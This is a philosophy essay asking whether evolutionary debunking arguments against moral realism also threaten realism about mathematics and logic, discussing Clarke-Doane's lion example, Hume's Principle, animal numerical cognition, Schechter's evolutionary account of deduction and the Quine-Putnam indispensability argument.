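Joyce thinks that the debunking argument does not reach mathematics. In *The Evolution of Morality* he considers the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 and writes that "we have no grasp of how this belief might have enhanced reproductive fitness" unless we assume that it is true. He needs to be right about this, because he says that his argument would be reduced to absurdity if the same logic showed that nobody is justified in believing that 1 + 1 = 2. Street, Allan Gibbard and Roger Crisp also think that mathematics is not affected. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gives a possible explanation. People who believed that 2 + 3 = 4 would have died out, he says, because 2 + 3 = 5.

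Clarke-Doane (2012) argues in *Morality and Mathematics* that the evolutionary challenge to moral realism applies equally to mathematical realism. If he is right, anyone who rejects moral realism because of this challenge also has reason to give up realism about numbers.

### Two lions

Suppose one lion is hiding behind bush A and another behind bush B. Someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 expects two lions and runs away. Someone who believes that 1 + 1 = 0 expects none, stays, and gets eaten. It looks as if the first person survives because 1 + 1 really is 2.

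Clarke-Doane thinks this is a confusion. A realist takes "1 + 1 = 2" to be about numbers. It means that the plus function takes 1 and 1 to 2, and neither the function nor the numbers were behind the bushes. The truth that mattered was about lions, and we can state it without mentioning numbers. Let A*x* mean that *x* is a lion behind bush A, and B*x* that *x* is a lion behind bush B. The symbol ∃ means "there is something such that", and ∀ means "everything is such that".

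1. ∃*x*(A*x* ∧ ∀*z*(A*z* → *z* = *x*)). There is a lion behind A, and any lion behind A is that lion.
2. ∃*x*(B*x* ∧ ∀*z*(B*z* → *z* = *x*)). There is a lion behind B, and any lion behind B is that lion.
3. ¬∃*x*(A*x* ∧ B*x*). No lion is behind both.
4. So ∃*x*∃*y*(*x* ≠ *y* ∧ (A*x* ∨ B*x*) ∧ (A*y* ∨ B*y*) ∧ ∀*z*((A*z* ∨ B*z*) → (*z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*))). There is a lion behind one of the bushes and a different lion behind one of them, and there are no others.

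The first two lines spell out "exactly one", and the fourth spells out "exactly two". The fourth follows from the other three by elementary logic, which is why the person who ran away was right about the lions.

Street says that a hunter's belief that he ought to feed his neighbor is useful whether or not it is true. On Clarke-Doane's account, the same is true of a belief about numbers, because it is useful for leading someone from what they have seen to a correct expectation about lions. If 1 + 1 had been 0 while the logical truths about lions stayed the same, the person who correctly believed that 1 + 1 = 0 would have been eaten, and the person who wrongly believed that it was 2 would have lived.

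### Could the numbers have differed on their own?

Leng, in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume’s Principle*, denies that we can make sense of this last supposition. She thinks anything we could call a number has to obey Hume's Principle:

*The number of Fs is the number of Gs if and only if the Fs and the Gs can be paired off one to one.*

This, together with the usual definitions of 1, 2 and plus, ties the facts about numbers to the facts about lions. If there is exactly one lion behind bush A, exactly one behind bush B, and no lion behind both, then the number of lions behind A is 1, the number behind B is 1, and the number behind either is 2, so 1 + 1 = 2. If 1 + 1 had been 0, one lion and another would have made no lions, and nobody would have gained by expecting two.

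Clarke-Doane argues that we can imagine arithmetic being different, since competent people disagree even about its basic claims, such as the claim that every number has a successor. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, for example, believes that finite numbers exist independently of us but denies that there are infinitely many of them. The full version of Hume's Principle implies that there are infinitely many. Leng answers that she needs only a restricted version, which applies to things like lions but not to numbers themselves, and which doesn't have this implication.

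She does not think this helps the debunker who wants to keep mathematical beliefs and reject moral ones. Our concept of morality arguably rules out two acts that differ only morally. If so, it is also hard to make sense of the moral facts changing while everything that shaped our moral beliefs stays the same.

In arithmetic, Hume's Principle connects something that could affect who survived with something that could not, as the premise that survival is good does in Enoch's explanation. It is a better premise, because someone who rejected it would hardly seem to understand what numbers are, whereas people who understand the word "good" can doubt that survival is good. But Hume's Principle implies that numbers exist. A nominalist, who thinks there are no numbers, can agree that numbers would obey the principle if there were any. The realist therefore needs some reason to believe in numbers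 before the principle can help explain why we are right about them.

### Lions, berries and everything else

In 2012 Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong objected that the formula about lions explains too little. Believing that 1 + 1 = 2 helped people deal with lions, but also with berries, spears and enemies. The truth that 1 + 1 = 2 seems to explain why the belief was useful in general, while a truth about lions does not.

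Clarke-Doane suggests three ways to make the explanation more general. One is to use second-order logic, which lets us say that for any properties F, G and H, if exactly one F is G, exactly one F is H, and no G is H, then exactly two Fs are G or H. This covers both lions and berries without mentioning numbers. But as he admits, many philosophers find our knowledge of second-order logic just as mysterious as our knowledge of arithmetic.

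Another way is to use a schema, a sentence with gaps into which we can put "lion", "berry" or any other word. Every completed sentence is an elementary logical truth. A schema is not itself true or false, though, so it is unclear how it could explain a general fact rather than just give us a way to explain each case. The remaining suggestion is to appeal to mereology, the theory of parts and wholes. This avoids numbers, but its principles look as necessary and as remote from experience as those of arithmetic, so someone could ask how we came to be right about them too.

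A debunker may not need this generality. Natural selection acted on particular encounters, one with lions and another with berries, rather than on the general fact, and a logical truth explains what happened in each. But as Schechter argued with his example of a thousand heads, explaining each case separately may not explain the pattern, and the usefulness of arithmetic does look like a single pattern. Still, if the pattern exists because all these cases have the same logical form, explaining it doesn't require a realm of numbers.

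### Truths that every explanation implies

Even if every explanation of our belief that 1 + 1 = 2 had to assume that the belief is true, this might not establish Joyce's conclusion. He would also need to assume that if the explanation of our beliefs implies that they are true, then it is no coincidence that they are true. Clarke-Doane calls this the Sufficiency Assumption.

Logic provides a counterexample. Because a logical truth holds whatever else is the case, every statement implies it. Suppose a man wakes from a fever convinced of a long logical formula that he has never tried to prove and that happens to be valid. A virus and a high temperature explain his conviction. That explanation therefore implies the formula, but he was still lucky to be right.

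Clarke-Doane thinks debunkers accept the assumption because they confuse justifying our beliefs with explaining why those beliefs are reliable. If a well-confirmed theory about our ancestors implied that 1 + 1 = 2, the evidence for the theory would arguably support the equation too, much as Harman thought physics supports mathematics. But we would still not know why people's beliefs about numbers match the facts, which is what Field asked.

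Joyce could say he meant the stronger claim that the belief's truth must *help explain* why it was useful. The feverish man is then no counterexample, since the formula does nothing to explain his fever. But the lion example casts doubt on this stronger claim.

### What animals and infants know about number

In *Numerical cognition and mathematical realism*, De Cruz (2016) points out that philosophers had been arguing about our ancestors' arithmetic without consulting the large scientific literature on how animals and infants deal with quantities. Chicks can tell two things from three, but not three from four or four from six. Babies look longer when adding one object to another seems to give one object than when it gives two, and psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. Rhesus monkeys that have seen four things and then four more will pick eight from two, four and eight,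 although they cannot predict exactly eight. Mosquitofish prefer a shoal of three to a shoal of two and a shoal of eight to a shoal of four, even when they can see only one fish at a time.

Researchers in the Serengeti played the roars of unfamiliar lions from a hidden tape recorder. When they played three voices, the probability that any lioness from the resident pride would approach was about 0.5 if four were present and close to 1 if seven were.

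Most researchers think two systems produce these abilities. One keeps track of up to three or sometimes four objects by holding each separately in working memory. It represents two objects roughly as a thing, another thing, and nothing else, which is very close to Clarke-Doane's way of writing "exactly two". The other system handles larger quantities, but only approximately. In monkeys, a brain cell that responds most strongly to four items also responds somewhat to anything between two and six. Human adults have the same limitation. When experimenters asked people to press a key a certain number of times while saying "the" aloud at each press, so that they could not count under their breath, their accuracy fell as the number grew.

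Sinnott-Armstrong's example is therefore a poor one. The first few steps of arithmetic came from natural selection, and the rest came from culture. De Cruz says that without counting or some other cultural tool we would not know whether 2 + 3 is 4, 5 or even 8, although we would know it is not 100. Children learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean in that order, and then notice that each further word in the list stands for one more thing than the word before it.

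The debunker's evolutionary premise has better support for the first steps in mathematics than for morality. Researchers have found the ability to tell small numbers apart in every species they have tested for it and in newborn babies, whereas infants' preference for helpful characters has not replicated well.

De Cruz nevertheless uses this research to defend realism. She grants that an antirealist can easily explain how animals handle up to three things, because the system for small collections needs only objects and their differences. For larger collections, she argues, scientists explain animals' behavior by citing facts about numbers. They would say, for example, that a lioness approaches the strangers because 7 is greater than 3 and the ratio between them is large enough for her to detect. De Cruz suggests that the best explanation of such abilities is that animals track numbers. She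 does not consider this argument decisive, but she challenges antirealists to give an equally plausible explanation without numbers.

Nominalists can probably meet the challenge. De Cruz herself distinguishes numbers, which are abstract, from the quantities of concrete things that animals perceive. To say that the pride outnumbers the strangers, we need only say that pairing each stranger with a different member of the pride would leave some members of the pride unpaired. A lioness who can detect this, even roughly, will win more fights. Nominalists can also accept the experimental finding that fish respond to how many fish are in a shoal rather than to how much space it takes up. Realists and nominalists expect the same behavior from the animals, so it is hard to see how further experiments of this kind could decide between them.

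### Beyond lions: set theory

Our ancestors did not survive by having correct beliefs about infinite sets. Yet mathematicians can state nearly all of mathematics within set theory, whose axioms are claims about which sets exist. The Power Set axiom, for example, is the claim that every set has a set of all its subsets. This seems harmless for a set of three things, which has eight subsets, but it also implies that there is an infinite set larger than the set of all natural numbers.

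Even if evolution guaranteed that we are right about 1 + 1 = 2, this would do little to support broader mathematical claims. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, notes that someone can accept that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 7 is prime while rejecting much of ordinary arithmetic. The mathematician Edward Nelson, for instance, rejected that every number has a successor.

Mathematicians, like moral philosophers, rely partly on what seems plausible, because a proof shows only that a theorem is true if the axioms are, and the axioms are often less obvious than the theorems. Clarke-Doane's example is the axiom of Replacement, according to which, if we use a definable rule to replace each member of a set with something, the results also form a set. He thinks this axiom is plausible mainly because it lets mathematicians prove other things they find plausible, just as a law of physics gains support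 from its predictions. Moral philosophers proceed similarly when they adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree.

Experts also disagree about the axioms. The logician George Boolos was not convinced that for every set there is a set of all its subsets. Hermann Weyl rejected a basic principle of calculus, that if some real numbers have an upper bound, they have a least upper bound. Most mathematicians have no view about which axioms are true, because they care about what follows from them, but Clarke-Doane says that disagreement is notorious among those who have a view. He adds that religion and self-interest explain a good deal of moral disagreement but little of the disagreement about sets. But nobody who believes in moral facts denies that it is wrong to burn babies for fun, just as nobody who believes in numbers denies that 1 + 1 = 2.

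Street's complaint that we test our values only against other values therefore seems to apply to set theory too. Set theorists test axioms against other mathematical judgments, and errors about infinity never affected anyone's survival. A realist can say that we investigate sets with the same general intelligence we use for everything else. General intelligence explains how we can work out what follows from an axiom, but not how we choose a true one.

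There is no reason to think that natural selection pushed us to believe the Power Set axiom, so the debunker cannot say that it did so regardless of whether the axiom is true. But Field's challenge, which is to explain why our mathematical beliefs are reliable, does not depend on selection. It is more pressing for infinite sets than for small numbers, because with infinite sets we cannot even point to situations, such as counting lions, in which true beliefs would have helped our ancestors survive. If moral realism is in trouble because nothing connects our moral beliefs with the facts, then mathematical realism has the same problem, and evolution is only one way to reveal it.

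### An argument that needs what it attacks

Woods (2017), in *Mathematics, Morality, and Self-Effacement*, looks for the difference between mathematics and morality in what a debunker has to assume. He interprets Harman's argument as an attempt to shift the burden of proof:

1. If the best explanation of why we hold certain beliefs does not involve their truth, we need some additional reason to go on holding them.
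2. The best explanation of our moral beliefs does not involve their truth.
3. So we need some additional reason to go on holding our moral beliefs.

Suppose we replace "moral" with "mathematical and logical" in the argument. To defend the second step, we then have to show that one explanation of our mathematical beliefs is better than another. We might argue that it is simpler because it assumes two kinds of thing and the other assumes three. This requires logic to work out what each explanation commits us to, and arithmetic to compare the totals. Judging how likely each explanation is would also require probability theory. So if we gave up logic and mathematics because of the argument, we would lose our grounds for accepting its second step. Woods calls such arguments self-effacing, and he thinks this gives us the additional reason we were looking for. The moral version does not have this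 defect, since we don't need moral beliefs to judge that one explanation is simpler than another.

Woods thinks this protects some logic, arithmetic and perhaps part of the theory of real numbers, which is far less than all of mathematics. Even the arithmetic is not quite secure, because we could do without numbers if we could make all the necessary comparisons with number-free formulas like the one about lions. Only the logic would then be safe, since we would need it to check that any proposed substitute was adequate. Woods hopes to defend other parts of mathematics by showing that they help to organize and explain the protected part.

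The first of Schechter's two replies is that a good argument can undermine its own premises. In a *reductio ad absurdum*, we suppose something is true, derive a conclusion that conflicts with it, and reject what we supposed. This seems right, but such an argument shows only that something we supposed is false. Someone who has used logic to reach that result is in a poor position to conclude that the mistake was trusting logic.

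His other reply is stronger. To stop believing elementary mathematics would be drastic, but the reliability challenge does not require it. We could instead give up the idea that mathematics is objective or that mathematical facts have no effect on us. A philosopher who concluded that arithmetic is true by convention, for example, could still count the assumptions of rival theories as she did before. An argument against mathematical realism therefore does not undermine its own premises.

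If Schechter is right, the contrast that Woods describes matters for Joyce, who attacks moral beliefs, but not for Street, who keeps the beliefs and attacks realism. A version of her argument aimed at mathematical realists could leave our mathematical beliefs unchallenged. In a later paper, Woods (2019) argues that debunking arguments are also self-effacing when aimed at morality and aesthetics, because these too play a role in how we judge explanations. If they do, the contrast is smaller than he first thought.

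### What parity would establish

Clarke-Doane extended his case in the book *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), which he summarizes in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024). He argues that our mathematical beliefs have no better claim than our moral beliefs to be self-evident, provable or supported by observation, and that their origins do not set them apart either. He concludes that anyone who rejects moral realism because we could not know the moral facts should reject mathematical realism too. This conclusion is awkward for naturalists who want to believe only in the world as science describes it. The physicist Sean Carroll, for instance, thinks that the world is fundamentally a vector rotating in an abstract space, and it is hard to believe this without believing in vectors.

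Parity is compatible with accepting realism about both subjects or rejecting it about both. A realist about numbers may conclude that moral realism is acceptable, while Field, who thinks that there are no numbers, can accept parity and reject both kinds of realism. Even if debunking arguments fail against both subjects, parity does not show that any moral belief is true, so moral realists still need a positive reason to believe in moral facts. *Ethics and Mathematics* (2010) presents the parity claim as plausible but grants that it depends on widely doubted theses in the philosophy of mathematics.

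Joyce says that his argument must not undermine the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, so parity would defeat it by his own standard. But that standard may be too demanding. Doubting that 1 + 1 = 2 sounds absurd because it sounds like doubting that one lion and another lion make two lions. Clarke-Doane's formula separates these claims, so a debunker can suspend judgment about numbers and still conclude that there are two lions in the bushes and run. Morality has no equally good substitute. If the hunter suspends judgment about whether he ought to repay his neighbor, he still knows that she fed him and that she is hungry, but he can't work out what to do from those facts alone. Someone who accepts parity may therefore reasonably find it much harder to give up morality than numbers.

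Clarke-Doane himself does not think that moral and mathematical realism must be accepted or rejected together. In the book, he argues that mathematicians can treat some disputes about axioms like disputes about rival geometries, where each side is right about its own system, but that we cannot settle what to do in this way. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, considers this a new position that may give mathematical realists an answer to the reliability challenge that traditional moral realists lack.

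In *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, Berry argues that mathematics differs from morality because mathematicians are free to study almost any structure they can describe coherently. If they had chosen different structures, they would have discovered different but equally genuine truths. So to explain why mathematicians are reliable, we may only need to explain how they recognize which descriptions are coherent. Moral realists cannot explain moral reliability this way, because they think a community with a different but coherent morality would be wrong.

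Berry's proposal would make mathematical knowledge much less mysterious if we could explain our knowledge of logic. Clarke-Doane's answer to Joyce also depends on logic, since the person who ran from the lions survived by drawing a valid inference. Logical facts, like numbers, do not seem to affect our brains, so we also need to explain how we came to reason validly.

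## Can evolution explain why we reason validly?

An inference is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are. People make simple inferences like the one about the lions all day and nearly always get them right. Schechter thinks natural selection could explain why. He wants to show that an evolutionary explanation is possible, so that we can regard logic as objective without treating our success at it as an enormous accident. He does not claim to know how deductive reasoning evolved.

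He uses "objective" to mean that logical truths do not depend on our thoughts, language or customs, and that only a few of the many possible ways of reasoning are correct. If every way of reasoning were correct, it would not be surprising that ours is.

### Having rules and having reliable rules

It is a logical truth that if the shop is open, and Ann is inside if it is open, then Ann is inside. To convince yourself of this, you can suppose that the shop is open and that Ann is inside if it is, infer that she is inside, and then drop the supposition. The main step follows a rule:

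*From "p" and "if p then q", infer "q".*

Schechter thinks we usually reach our logical beliefs in this way, so the beliefs are reliable because our deductive reasoning is. Explaining why the reasoning is reliable then involves two questions. The operational question is how the workings of our mechanism for deductive reasoning make it reliable. The etiological question is how we came to have a reliable mechanism.

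Answering the operational question for eyesight requires a detailed account of light, the eye and the brain. The answer to the etiological question is that ancestors who saw their surroundings accurately had more descendants. The operational question is much easier to answer for deduction. We reason by applying rules that cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This answer does not require logical facts to affect our brains.

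The etiological question of how we came to reason validly is harder, because we might have had bad rules. For example, people might have been certain that it had rained whenever they saw a wet road, on the grounds that rain makes roads wet.

Schechter (2010) argues in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic* that explaining why we have our particular rules of inference does not explain why we have reliable ones, even though those rules are necessarily reliable. Suppose that on every day in March the number of people who rode the New York subway was prime. Explaining why each person did or did not ride would not explain why the totals were *all* prime. A good explanation of how we came to have reliable rules therefore has to give their reliability some role in explaining why we have them.

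Two other proposals fail to do this. Some philosophers say that we have a faculty of rational insight, which lets us see that an inference is good. But then we need to explain how we came to have a reliable one. Others say that our rules come with our concepts, since nobody understands "and" unless they are willing to infer "q" from "p and q". Schechter replies that a concept can come with bad rules. French soldiers in the First World War called Germans "boches". Someone who used the word would infer that any German was a boche, and that any boche was brutish and uncivilized. The soldiers understood the word, but its rules led them from truths to falsehoods. So even if our logical concepts come with good rules, we still have to explain why we have concepts of that kind.

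### Water, vodka and two groves

Schechter begins his own explanation with the usefulness of logical concepts such as "or" and "not", which is less obvious than it seems. If the senses provide only simple beliefs, such as that there is a lion behind bush A, and only simple beliefs lead to action, then logical concepts could help only in inferring some simple beliefs from others. But they add no simple conclusions to those that people could already infer from simple premises without them.

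Schechter rejects both suppositions. Seeing that there is no dog in the room already gives you a belief containing "no". Complex beliefs also affect what we do. A thirsty woman who thinks a glass contains water will pick it up, and if she thinks it contains vodka she will look elsewhere. If she thinks it contains either water or vodka, she should first take a closer look or a small sip. She could manage without "or" if she had a special concept of water-or-vodka, but she would need a new concept for every such combination, and one word that works for all of them is much more efficient.

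Rules of inference are useful because information arrives a piece at a time. Suppose a man learns that a predator is in one of two groves, and a friend later tells him that it is not in the far one. He should conclude that it is in the near one. If he draws the wrong conclusion, or none, he may walk into the predator.

How such reasoning could help anyone is an old puzzle, since a valid conclusion adds no information to the premises. In every possible situation where both of the man's premises are true, the predator is in the near grove. Schechter answers that deduction puts information into a more usable form. A man who believes both premises has no particular urge to avoid the near grove until he puts them together and draws the conclusion.

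### Why not rules that are merely useful?

Selection favors what is useful, and accurate beliefs are not always the most useful ones. The philosopher Stephen Stich made this argument against evolutionary defences of human rationality. Suppose that an animal uses 1 unit of energy to run from a rustle in the grass and loses 100 if a predator catches it. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If the chance is usually 2%, an animal that always takes the rustle for a predator will be wrong 98 times out of 100 and still do better than one that waits to make sure.

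Schechter grants this but thinks deduction is different. We apply the same rules to predators, food and friends, so no one kind of error would generally be useful. An almost valid rule would also tend to be more complicated than a valid one, because it would need exceptions. Careful reasoning is slow, but it is worth the time when the stakes are high and the decision can wait. Schechter's main example is long-term planning. A band preparing for winter has to combine what different people have learned at different times about game, weather and stores, and it may starve if it reasons badly.

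The point about simplicity is weaker than the other two. Inferring rain from a wet road is simple and often useful, but not valid. Schechter would presumably say that we treat such inferences as good guesses and keep deduction for cases where we need to be sure. But then the need to be sure, rather than the simplicity of valid rules, explains why we have them.

An evolutionary explanation also faces two difficulties about how far our reliability extends. Our ancestors gained nothing from reasoning correctly about the geology of Mars or how to make a cheese soufflé, yet our rules work for these subjects too. The rules are also *necessarily* truth-preserving, so they would work however different the world had been. Our ancestors' survival depended only on the actual world, and it is hard to see how a rule's success in other possible worlds could have helped them.

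Schechter answers both difficulties in the same way. Selection favored rules that preserved truth on a limited range of subjects and were easy to store and use. General rules meet both requirements, and their wider reliability is a by-product. This seems right in the case of the man and the two groves. The rule he follows is to infer "q" from "p or q" and "not p", whether or not "p" and "q" are about groves. Its form alone guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, whatever the world is like.

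By-product explanations can be unsatisfying. If we reasoned validly only because our ancestors had evolved large ears, our success would still look like an accident. But in this case, selection favored a trait that was itself a kind of reliability.

### Four cards

Any explanation of why we reason validly has to deal with evidence that we often don't. The best-known evidence comes from a task the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and are told that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other.

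The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Turning over the 4 can't reveal a violation, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested were right. Of all 128, 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose A alone.

Later results depend heavily on what the rule is about. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments and compared how often people made each of the four standard choices. The correct choice made up 19% of these responses when the rule was abstract, like the rule about vowels, and 29% when it concerned everyday matters such as where people travel and how. It made up 64% when the task was to find people who might be breaking a rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer.

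Schechter thinks such mistakes are mostly errors of performance rather than competence. Someone makes an error of competence if she has the wrong rules, and an error of performance if she misapplies the right ones, as when a tired waiter who can add gets a long bill wrong. Schechter also limits his claim to the logical beliefs we hold after reflecting on them and discussing them, which Wason's students had not done. He claims that those beliefs are mostly true.

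The students' mistakes differ from the waiter's, though, because so many students made the same ones. The drinking results may show that people have the right rule but fail to apply it to letters and numbers, or that they are good at catching rule-breakers and have no general rule at all. Some psychologists think we reason only with special mechanisms for particular subjects. Schechter replies that we would then have to explain why each mechanism is reliable and how we ever arrive at general logical truths. He is right, but if these psychologists are right too, he could not use his by-product explanation, which assumes that the rules are general.

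Researchers also disagree about whether the students were wrong. *From is to ought, and back* describes the view of Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who interpret the "if" in terms of probability. For them, the rule is about how likely an even number is, given a vowel, and turning over the 4 may be a sensible way to investigate that. Similarly, to find out whether a certain mushroom makes people ill, it makes more sense to ask sick people what they ate than to question everyone who is well. If Oaksford and Chater are right, we can learn little from the task about whether people's deductive rules are valid.

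### Does logic need this kind of explanation?

Paul Horwich thinks facts about numbers or morality puzzle us because most of the facts we deal with are physical, and we wrongly expect all facts to be like them. He holds that we can know physical facts only if they are suitably connected with our beliefs, but that knowledge of other subjects needs no such connection. Horwich did not discuss logic here, but Schechter reports that Horwich agreed to extend the argument to reliability challenges.

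Schechter replies that this would make silly views too easy to defend. For example, a man might claim to know all about the customs of immaterial gremlins that nobody could ever detect. If we asked how he could have found out, he could say that we were overgeneralizing from physical things.

He adds that the pattern we want to explain is a fact about the physical world, because it is a pattern in what people believe. Suppose someone tosses a coin a thousand times and it lands heads on exactly the prime-numbered tosses. Primes are not physical objects, but we would still want to know why the coin landed that way.

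### Could logic have been different?

Hartry Field, who pressed the reliability challenge for mathematics, doubts that logic faces one. He thinks the worry comes from the thought that our logical beliefs would have been the same even if the logical facts had been different. We can make some sense of this if the difference is small. But to work out what we would have believed if logic had been radically different, we would have to reason in that other logic, and we have no idea how.

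Schechter answers that we need only imagine ourselves being different while the logical facts stay the same. We can easily describe people who are sure it has rained whenever the road is wet, and ask why we are not like them. A defender of Modal Security will ask whether we could easily have been like them. If Schechter's evolutionary account is right, perhaps we could not easily have been, but we need the account to know that.

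Field has another objection, aimed at evolutionary explanations in particular. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but selection favored hearts because they pump. We can tell because hearts that thumped without pumping would not have spread. Schechter wants to say that selection favored our ancestors' way of reasoning because it was correct. Field's rival description is that selection favored that particular way of reasoning, which happens to be correct. To test these descriptions as we did with hearts, we would have to imagine our ancestors reasoning the same way in a world where a different logic was correct, and Field thinks this makes no sense.

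One of Schechter's replies is that the objection would undermine any evolutionary explanation. For example, we cannot separate having a heart that pumps blood from having a heart that pumps blood while logic is as it actually is. This is no reason to doubt that selection favored hearts because they pump blood.

His better reply is that selection probably didn't favor exactly one logic. Intuitionistic logic, for example, lacks the general principle that for every statement, either it or its negation is true. Ancestors who reasoned intuitionistically would probably have managed just as well. If several logics would have served, what mattered was presumably that they are all roughly correct, powerful enough to be useful and simple enough to use. We can test this by imagining that our ancestors reasoned by different rules, while keeping logic itself the same. But if our ancestors would have done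 as well with or without this principle, natural selection cannot explain how we came to be right about it.

### An Athenian invention?

Seitz (2020), in *A Mind Selected by Needs*, accepts that our ancestors evolved to plan but denies that planning gave them deduction. A plan only has to work often enough, so planners don't need rules with no possible counterexamples. Seitz also objects that Schechter shows only that deduction *could* have evolved, whereas we want to know what actually happened.

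Seitz's evidence includes the wooden hunting spears from Schöningen in Germany, which are about 400,000 years old. To make one, people had to cut down a young tree, strip off the branches and bark, and shape the shaft so that it balanced about a third of the way along, using several stone tools they had to make beforehand. Seitz thinks this work required people to combine information about many subjects, and that hunting in groups required shared standards of reasoning, since hunters out of sight of one another had to reach the same conclusions from the same information. But he thinks deduction itself is only about 2,500 years old. According to the history he follows, members of the Athenian elite developed it for debates, where an opponent who has accepted the premises of a valid argument must accept the conclusion or take back a premise.

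*The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning*, a blog post from a research project on the history of deduction, defends a similar view. It compares deduction to writing, which draws on abilities everyone has but takes long training. On this view, deduction involves being willing to reason from premises one does not know to be true or even believe. Studies of people without schooling, such as Alexander Luria's, suggest that people have to learn to do this.

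Children seem to use at least one valid rule much earlier. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, tested 36 toddlers aged 2.3 to 3.2 years, who had no schooling and little experience with logical words. The toddlers ruled out the alternatives before settling on an answer when they learned a new word, learned a fact about someone or worked out who had won a race. The man reasons about the groves in the same way. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* cites evidence of similar reasoning in infants who cannot yet talk, great apes, baboons and grey parrots.

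The evidence from animals is less secure. An ape that finds one cup empty may just try the next, without concluding that the food must be there. In *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, Jones and Call (2025) describe an intense debate about how far inference guides other species' decisions.

Seitz allows in a footnote that people may have been using this rule and the rule about Ann and the shop since the time of the spears. His disagreement with Schechter is therefore smaller than it looks. Seitz may be right that the Greeks invented the practice of accepting only arguments with no possible counterexample, and Schechter may be right that people already followed some valid rules.

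A cultural origin could also answer the etiological question. If debaters dropped any rule to which an opponent found a counterexample, the surviving rules would tend to be valid, and their validity would help to explain why they survived. But the debaters must already have understood that an argument with true premises and a false conclusion is faulty, so some logical ability must predate the debates. Schechter suspects that natural selection explains a core of our deductive ability and that social causes explain the rest.

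Seitz goes further and concludes that logic is a human creation, with no truths independent of us. Asking how we know logical truths would then be like asking how we know the rules of chess. However, chess players could agree to let the king move two squares without making a mistake. Suppose a community agreed to infer from "the predator is in the near grove or the far grove" and "it is not in the far grove" that it is *not* in the near grove. That community would lose members to predators. Seitz can say that our rule is the better tool, but he would still have to explain why it is better on every subject we try it on.

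### Why the explanation does not carry over to morality

A moral realist can give the same kind of answer to the operational question as Schechter, by saying that our moral reasoning is reliable because we apply moral principles that are necessarily true. But she also has to explain how we came to have true principles, and Schechter thinks morality may be the most troublesome case. He sees only a weak connection between reasoning correctly about morality and leaving descendants, since doing the right thing often gets in the way of our goals.

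The man near the groves needed a true belief about the predator. A rule is reliable if it consistently leads people from true premises to true beliefs, so we can explain why the rule helped him without adding a further realm of logical facts. By contrast, on Street's account the hunter's belief that he ought to feed his neighbor would have helped him even if it were false.

The moral realist therefore cannot use the by-product explanation as it stands. Schechter starts from a limited range of subjects on which selection favored true conclusions and explains our wider reliability as a side effect. To do the same for morality, the realist needs some moral questions on which true answers helped people survive because they were true. Naturalists such as Sterelny and Fraser can point to questions about cooperation, but non-naturalists have nothing similar.

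They also cannot get moral knowledge from logic itself, since reasoning can be valid even when its premises are bad. Someone who believes that outsiders do not matter, and that the people across the river are outsiders, can validly conclude that those people do not matter.

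## Indispensability to science and to deliberation

Realists who cannot explain why their beliefs are reliable may still have good reason to hold them. In mathematics, the best-known reason is that numbers are indispensable to science. Enoch argues that we have a similar reason to believe in irreducibly normative truths, which are non-natural truths about what we have reason to do. He thinks we need them whenever we decide what to do.

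The mathematical argument comes from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam. Paseau and Baker put it in lay terms: science cannot do without mathematics, so anyone who believes science had better believe mathematics. In premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. We should believe in everything that our best scientific theories cannot do without.
2. Our best scientific theories cannot do without numbers and other mathematical objects.
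3. So we should believe in numbers and other mathematical objects.

According to Newton's law of gravitation, for example, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Only numbers have products and squares, so anyone who accepts the law seems to accept that there are numbers measuring masses and distances. Putnam thought it dishonest to rely on numbers in physics every day and then deny that they exist.

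Quine supported step 1 with holism, the view that evidence supports whole theories rather than single claims. If an eclipse happens when astronomers said it would, that supports everything they used in the prediction, including the arithmetic. But scientists also use assumptions they know to be false. The philosopher Penelope Maddy pointed out that they treat the ocean as infinitely deep when they study waves, and their success is not evidence that it is infinitely deep.

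Paseau and Baker find it striking that the indispensability argument justifies mathematics from outside mathematics. It therefore covers only the mathematics that scientists use. Quine accepted this and regarded the highest reaches of set theory as recreation.

### Physics without numbers

Field, who posed the reliability challenge, rejects step 2. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), he rewrote Newton's theory of gravity so that it refers to points of space and time but not to numbers. Instead of giving distances in meters, he says that one point lies between two others, or that two points are as far apart as another two. For example, to express that A is twice as far from B as C is from D, he can say that there is a point M between A and B, and that M is as far from each of them as C is from D. He treats the theory's other quantities similarly.

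Calculating in this language would be hopelessly slow, and Field did not want physicists to adopt it. He therefore had to explain why they can safely go on using numbers if there are none. His answer is that mathematics is conservative. Let N be any set of claims about the physical world that do not mention mathematical objects, and let A be another claim of this kind. A mathematical theory M is conservative if the following always holds:

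*If A follows from N together with M, then A follows from N alone.*

Suppose a farmer has 21 hens and 20 nesting boxes, and every hen is in a box. Since 21 is greater than 20, she concludes that at least two hens are sharing a box. She could have reached the same conclusion without numbers, using a very long version of the formula about the lions. Arithmetic gave her a shortcut, and if arithmetic is conservative, the shortcut will never lead her from truths about hens to a falsehood about hens, even if arithmetic itself is not true.

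By contrast, when physicists add a theory about electrons to what they already know about vapor trails, they can predict trails they could not have predicted before. Field can therefore believe in electrons and still treat numbers as a useful fiction.

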